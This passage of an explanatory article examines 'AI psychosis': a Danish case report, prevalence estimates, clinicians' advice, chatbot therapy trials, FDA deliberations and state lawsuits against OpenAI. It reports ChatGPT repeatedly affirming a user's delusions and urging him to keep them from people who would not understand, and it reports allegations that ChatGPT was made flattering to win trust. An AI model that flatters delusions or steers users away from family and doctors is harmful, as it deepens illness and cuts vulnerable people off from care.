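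About three months before he went into hospital, the man had uploaded some 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. He felt the answer read "as though it knew me". Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT repeatedly affirmed these ideas and urged him not to share them with people who would not understand. His doctors eventually diagnosed a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

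Several details suggest that ChatGPT contributed to his illness. His family noticed a change about eight weeks before he was admitted to hospital, and his intense use came before that. He drank only occasionally and took no drugs, and physical tests found nothing wrong. His smartwatch showed that he generally slept about eight hours a night, so sleep loss is a less likely explanation than it was for Ms. A. Seven months after leaving hospital he had no symptoms and a full-time job, although he had never taken the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed.

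Other details make the case less clear. He was finishing a master's thesis while a close relative was dying and both his parents were seriously ill, and bipolar disorder often begins at his age. His growing absorption in ChatGPT could have been an early sign of mania. He also continued to use it in hospital, where it kept confirming his delusions while he appeared to improve. However, he later admitted that he was still psychotic when he was discharged and had known what to say to get out.

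He is certain that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT, and his doctors agree, though they acknowledge that they cannot know what would have happened without it. The case shows that severe delusions can develop alongside heavy chatbot use in someone with no known psychiatric risk, but it can't establish that the chatbot was necessary or how often this happens. Vanderbilt's three catalyst cases, about one for every 72,000 patients in the search, suggest that it is uncommon.

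In a conference abstract also titled *Delusions by design?*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) conclude that current evidence points to chatbots reinforcing delusions rather than causing new cases of schizophrenia. The Danish case is compatible with this, because a single manic episode with full recovery is not schizophrenia.

### How many people might be affected?

The largest number in this debate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. Multiplying the two gives

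0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people a week.

That is not a count of people with psychosis. OpenAI warns that its system must accept some false alarms in order to catch enough real cases, and that its estimates may change materially. Even a low error rate matters when the condition is rare. If the system wrongly flagged just one healthy user in 2,000, it would produce about 400,000 false alarms a week, leaving only about 160,000 real cases among the 560,000. (The error rate here is invented, since OpenAI did not publish one.)

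The estimate also doesn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms, because it has no comparison group. Some people will be psychotic or manic in any given week whether or not they use a chatbot. If that were true of one user in a thousand, ChatGPT would have 800,000 such users a week without having made any of them ill. A useful study would follow similar people who use chatbots to different extents and record who becomes ill and when.

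Bergson and colleagues consider their figure of 0.013% (28 of 215,712 patients) to be in line with OpenAI's. But they counted patients over more than three years, while OpenAI counted users in a single week and, separately, messages. So the similarity between 0.013% of patients and OpenAI's 0.01% of messages is not good evidence that either figure is right.

Hospital records probably miss many cases. According to PsyPost, Østergaard and his colleagues searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region. They found a rising number of entries about possible harm from chatbots. Østergaard told Neuroscience News that they were seeing only "the tip of the iceberg", because cases were recorded only if staff learned of the chatbot use and wrote it down. He also thought that part of the rise reflected greater awareness among staff, so the increase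 does not show how quickly the harm was growing.

At the Vanderbilt rate, a psychiatrist who had treated 1,000 patients would have about an 88% chance of never having seen a case. If the notes had missed nine cases out of ten, the chance would still be about 27%. The fact that King has not seen AI directly worsen symptoms is therefore weak evidence that it never does. Torous's experience carries more weight because he specialises in psychosis and should meet such patients more often.

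Other clinicians have seen more cases. The New York Times heard mostly negative accounts from over 100 therapists and psychiatrists, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*. A Vanderbilt psychologist reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI, some of whom may also be among the 28 in the hospital's study. A forensic psychiatrist in California said that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of the roughly 30 people she had evaluated over violent felony charges. Both clinicians work with unusual groups of patients, and clinicians with a striking case have more reason to talk to a reporter, so these accounts are compatible with King seeing fewer cases in general practice.

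### The argument over the name

Part of the disagreement is about what "AI psychosis" implies. Sarma shares Pierre's preference for "AI-associated psychosis" because he thinks the shorter phrase suggests that AI directly causes the illness. James MacCabe of King's College London told Hart that even "psychosis" may be wrong, because the reported cases mostly involve delusions without the other symptoms. His colleague Morrin uses "AI-associated delusions", which he considers more agnostic, according to a Guardian report quoted on Slashdot.

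Torous told Harvard that reporters use the label "AI psychosis" whenever AI is involved at all, which makes it harder to notice the people for whom a chatbot may really have been the trigger. He would rather doctors asked whether AI was the catalyst in a particular case.

Researchers also disagree about whether the phenomenon is new. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that people with psychosis have long built books, films and new technologies into their delusions. Torous accepts the parallel with radio and television but sees a difference, because a psychiatrist can explain that a television doesn't talk to its viewers, whereas a chatbot does reply. Augustin and colleagues suggest that people may now be constructing delusions with a technology as well as about it, but treat this as a hypothesis to test.

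HCPLive's article on King's April 2026 interview does not use the term "AI psychosis".

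## What does King advise clinicians and regulators to do?

King advises clinicians to ask about AI when they take a patient's history, along with the usual questions about sleep, alcohol and medication. She told HCPLive in April 2026 that clinicians should find out how often a patient uses it and for what, and look out for excessive use or use in place of social support. This is sensible advice whether or not chatbots cause illness, because a patient who is up until four every morning talking to ChatGPT needs help with the lost sleep.

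Asking every patient about chatbots makes the question feel less like an accusation. HCPLive's March feature reported that experts recommend asking without judgement, since a patient who expects a lecture may say no. Thomas Kim, a psychiatrist in Austin, gives similar advice in Pierce's Texas Medical Association article, *Use of AI Chatbots Grows in Mental Health Care; Physicians Can Help*. He would ask about chatbots the way doctors ask about access to firearms or experience of abuse.

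The purpose of chatbot use matters as much as the hours spent on it. An hour a day is cause for concern if the person is asking whether the neighbours are sending signals, but not if they are asking about recipes. HCPLive's article gives no threshold for excessive use, so clinicians must judge for themselves. Torous suggests sorting use into what seems helpful, what needs monitoring and what calls for intervention. Using a chatbot in place of friends or relatives deserves particular attention because friends and relatives may notice early that someone is becoming ill, as the Danish patient's family did.

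King also said that patients may not realise their chats aren't confidential. A psychiatrist has a legal duty to protect what a patient discloses about an affair or illegal drugs, but the company behind a chatbot generally doesn't. Clinicians need some tact when warning a patient who already fears surveillance, because a company may in fact store his conversations.

When a patient brings printouts, King usually reads them and discusses them with him. They show what the patient asked and, just as usefully, what he left out. UCSF psychiatrists hope chat logs will also help them understand how delusions develop alongside chatbot use. But patients choose which pages to print, so a few reassuring pages may not represent months of conversation.

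If a chatbot disputes a diagnosis, as one did for King's patient with schizophrenia, King recommends that the clinician and patient carefully review the symptoms and earlier assessments together. The clinician has to take the review seriously, since the diagnosis could be wrong. Richard Miller, a psychiatrist in Rhode Island who sees similar patients, told HCPLive (2026) how clinicians can welcome a patient's curiosity while correcting misinformation. A patient who feels mocked for consulting ChatGPT may keep using it but stop telling his doctor.

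### An imaginary appointment

To see how these steps fit together, suppose a 24-year-old man with schizophrenia comes for a routine check. His psychiatrist asks about sleep and alcohol, then whether he uses ChatGPT or anything like it. He says he talks to it most nights from one until three, mainly about his medication, and that he no longer sees much of his brother.

She asks to see one of the patient's conversations with the chatbot. He had asked whether his medication could make him feel tired and flat, and the chatbot correctly answered that it could. He then described his worries and asked what condition he had. The chatbot suggested an anxiety disorder, but he had not told it about the voices that put him in hospital last spring.

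The psychiatrist tells him that ChatGPT was right about the side effects. She then goes through the hospital notes with him and asks whether he has heard voices since. He admits that he halved his dose two weeks ago. They agree on a different drug that may be less sedating, an appointment the next week and a call to his brother. She explains that his chats don't have the same privacy protection as his medical records.

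If she had only told him to stop using ChatGPT, she might not have learned about the halved dose. Finding it early could prevent a relapse, but King's advice is based on clinical judgement, not on a trial showing that such questions improve patients' health.

Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues (2026) give family doctors similar guidance in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, recommending that they treat chatbots as an addition to professional care. In their *Clinical Summary*, they recommend screening for dependence and warn against relying on chatbots to assess a crisis.

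### How many clinicians see this?

In April 2026, the American Psychological Association surveyed 1,242 licensed American psychologists. More than three-quarters said that patients discussed AI in therapy, and 39% had spoken with patients who used it to diagnose themselves, according to the association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*.

Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% noticed that patients felt supported or validated, and 41% said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills. But 36% reported that patients became dependent on a chatbot, and 15% reported that patients developed distorted thinking or delusions.

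The last figure counts psychologists, not patients, so a psychologist with one such patient out of 60 counts as much as one with ten. "Distorted thinking" is much broader than delusion and can include a student's conviction that one failed exam has ruined her life. Almost all the psychologists (97%) agreed that chatbots may reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs, but that is an opinion about what could happen.

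Only 6.3% of the psychologists invited completed the survey, and those with experiences of chatbots to report may have been more likely to take part. The results still support King's advice to ask patients about chatbot use. They include only what patients mentioned or psychologists noticed, so actual use may well be higher.

The association also advises users to ask a chatbot to challenge their thinking and not to let chatbot use interfere with their sleep or social life. A clinician could pass on both suggestions, although someone with a delusion is unlikely to ask for counterarguments.

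### Can AI "augment care"?

King is unsure what role AI will have in psychiatry. She told HCPLive that "ideally it would help augment care", but also thought it could disrupt traditional models of treatment as companies sell mental health tools directly to the public. Her comparison of AI therapy to a friend's advice suggests that, for now, people might use it for ideas about getting through a bad week, but shouldn't change their medication based on it alone.

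Therabot, Dartmouth College's therapy chatbot, appeared in the May 2025 AFP story that quoted King. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) describes a trial of the app in 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly gave 106 of them access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four weeks without prompts.

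Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that Therabot users' depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51%, anxiety by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. Some users would have improved anyway, so the comparison with the waiting list is more informative. Therabot users did significantly better than people on the waiting list in all three groups.

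Comparing Therabot's users with people on a waiting list can't show why the users did better, because they received daily attention and expected to benefit, while the others received nothing. Heinz and colleagues therefore want future trials to compare Therabot with another activity and with a similar amount of human therapy.

Therabot also had much closer supervision than ChatGPT, which people use alone at home with nobody to step in. Its developers trained it on conversations that experts wrote, after models trained on online support forums and therapy transcripts gave unsafe or ineffective replies. Staff monitored every message in near real time. Across more than 25,000 messages, they intervened only 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice.

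The trial provides no evidence on whether Therabot is safe for people with psychosis or mania. The researchers excluded people with active psychosis or bipolar disorder, according to Veeva's *chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* notes that most chatbot studies cover mild to moderate depression and anxiety and often leave out severe or high-risk cases. These exclusions protect participants, but they also leave out the people to whom King's warning about reinforcement is most relevant.

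A chatbot built for therapy may not work better than a general one, either. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to use a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks. Both chatbots reduced scores on one depression questionnaire by a little under half a standard deviation compared with no chatbot. Neither chatbot significantly affected anxiety or well-being, and the therapy chatbot did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure.

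This was a pilot trial, too small to detect modest differences, and it excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. It suggests that careful design may matter more for safety than for average benefit. A chatbot could help most people with low mood about as much as other chatbots do, yet respond much worse to the few users who have delusions.

Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that several more trials were finishing or about to start in July 2026. Jacobson and Michael Heinz, who lead the project, have founded a company to eventually release Therabot. Heinz said in 2025 that no generative AI was ready to work "fully autonomously" in mental health care.

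### The argument from access

King's advice depends on the patient having a clinician to ask the questions, but many people don't have one. HCPLive's feature mentions waiting lists of three to six months in the US, and Jacobson estimates that there are 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. He told AFP that even ten times as many therapists would be too few. Kim worries that chatbots offer patients an "easier wrong", but accepts that cost, distance and waiting lists drive people to them.

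Some users say chatbots help. A man called Darren told AFP, in the story printed by Dawn, that ChatGPT was helping him manage traumatic stress. "I feel like it's working for me," he said. One person's account can't show what would have happened without ChatGPT, but the two trials make it plausible that others benefit too. Someone with mild depression who can't get an appointment before spring may realistically have no other help.

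The argument is much weaker for someone who is becoming psychotic. The trials give no reason to expect a benefit, and a chatbot that makes a delusion more convincing could delay treatment. A person at home may not know which of these groups he belongs to. He might start by asking about stress at work and only later come to believe that his colleagues are following him. A doctor who asks King's questions could catch that change, but if he has no doctor, any safeguard has to come from the product or the people around him.

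### What regulators have done

King told HCPLive that AI needs stronger regulation, but the article doesn't include any specific rules she would support. The American Psychiatric Association has been more specific. Its senior director of practice policy, Brooke Trainum, spoke on 6 November 2025 to an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. She called for a standard "AI facts label", clinical involvement in high-risk uses and continued monitoring after products go on sale. Like King, she warned that people were confiding in chatbots that are not confidential. She added that HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, does not protect the data that wellness products collect.

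According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Trainum said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI could deliver mental health treatment. Jacobson presented the Therabot trial at the same meeting and argued against rules that would limit such tools to a single diagnosis or to prescription use. Trainum's statement is blunt but defensible, because a single trial that compared a constantly supervised chatbot with a waiting list doesn't show that a chatbot can treat patients by itself.

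The FDA asked the committee to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression. Its *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that members saw earlier and wider access to therapy, especially in rural areas, as a likely benefit. They wanted warnings about overuse and doubted that people on waiting lists were a suitable comparison group in trials. They worried more about a version that people could buy without a prescription and that would diagnose them without a clinician.

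The meeting did not focus on general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, which King's patients use. The FDA's authority over software depends largely on the software's intended use, so a company that markets a chatbot as a treatment for depression faces different rules from one that sells a general assistant. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, told the committee that the similar distinction between wellness products and medical devices was flawed, because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot, argued earlier in the hearing that existing FDA rules covered the main risks of low-risk wellness tools.

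The FDA's next public step, in August 2026, was a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices of all kinds, on which it asked for comments (FDA, 2026). The paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong answer would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A chatbot that treats psychosis without a clinician would presumably rank high on both. The FDA received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026) in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a tracker for an app company, found that by late September the FDA had authorised 1,614 AI-enabled devices, but no generative AI product for a mental health condition.

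State governments have used consumer protection law, which applies whether or not ChatGPT is a medical device. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust, including by reinforcing delusions. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) also reports an allegation of "encouraging paranoia".

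OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", along with parental controls and break reminders, and that it wanted industry-wide policies. The states' allegation about delusions resembles King's remark about amplification, but their cases also depend on what OpenAI told its customers. A court could find that the company misled people about ChatGPT's safety without deciding whether ChatGPT had made anyone psychotic.
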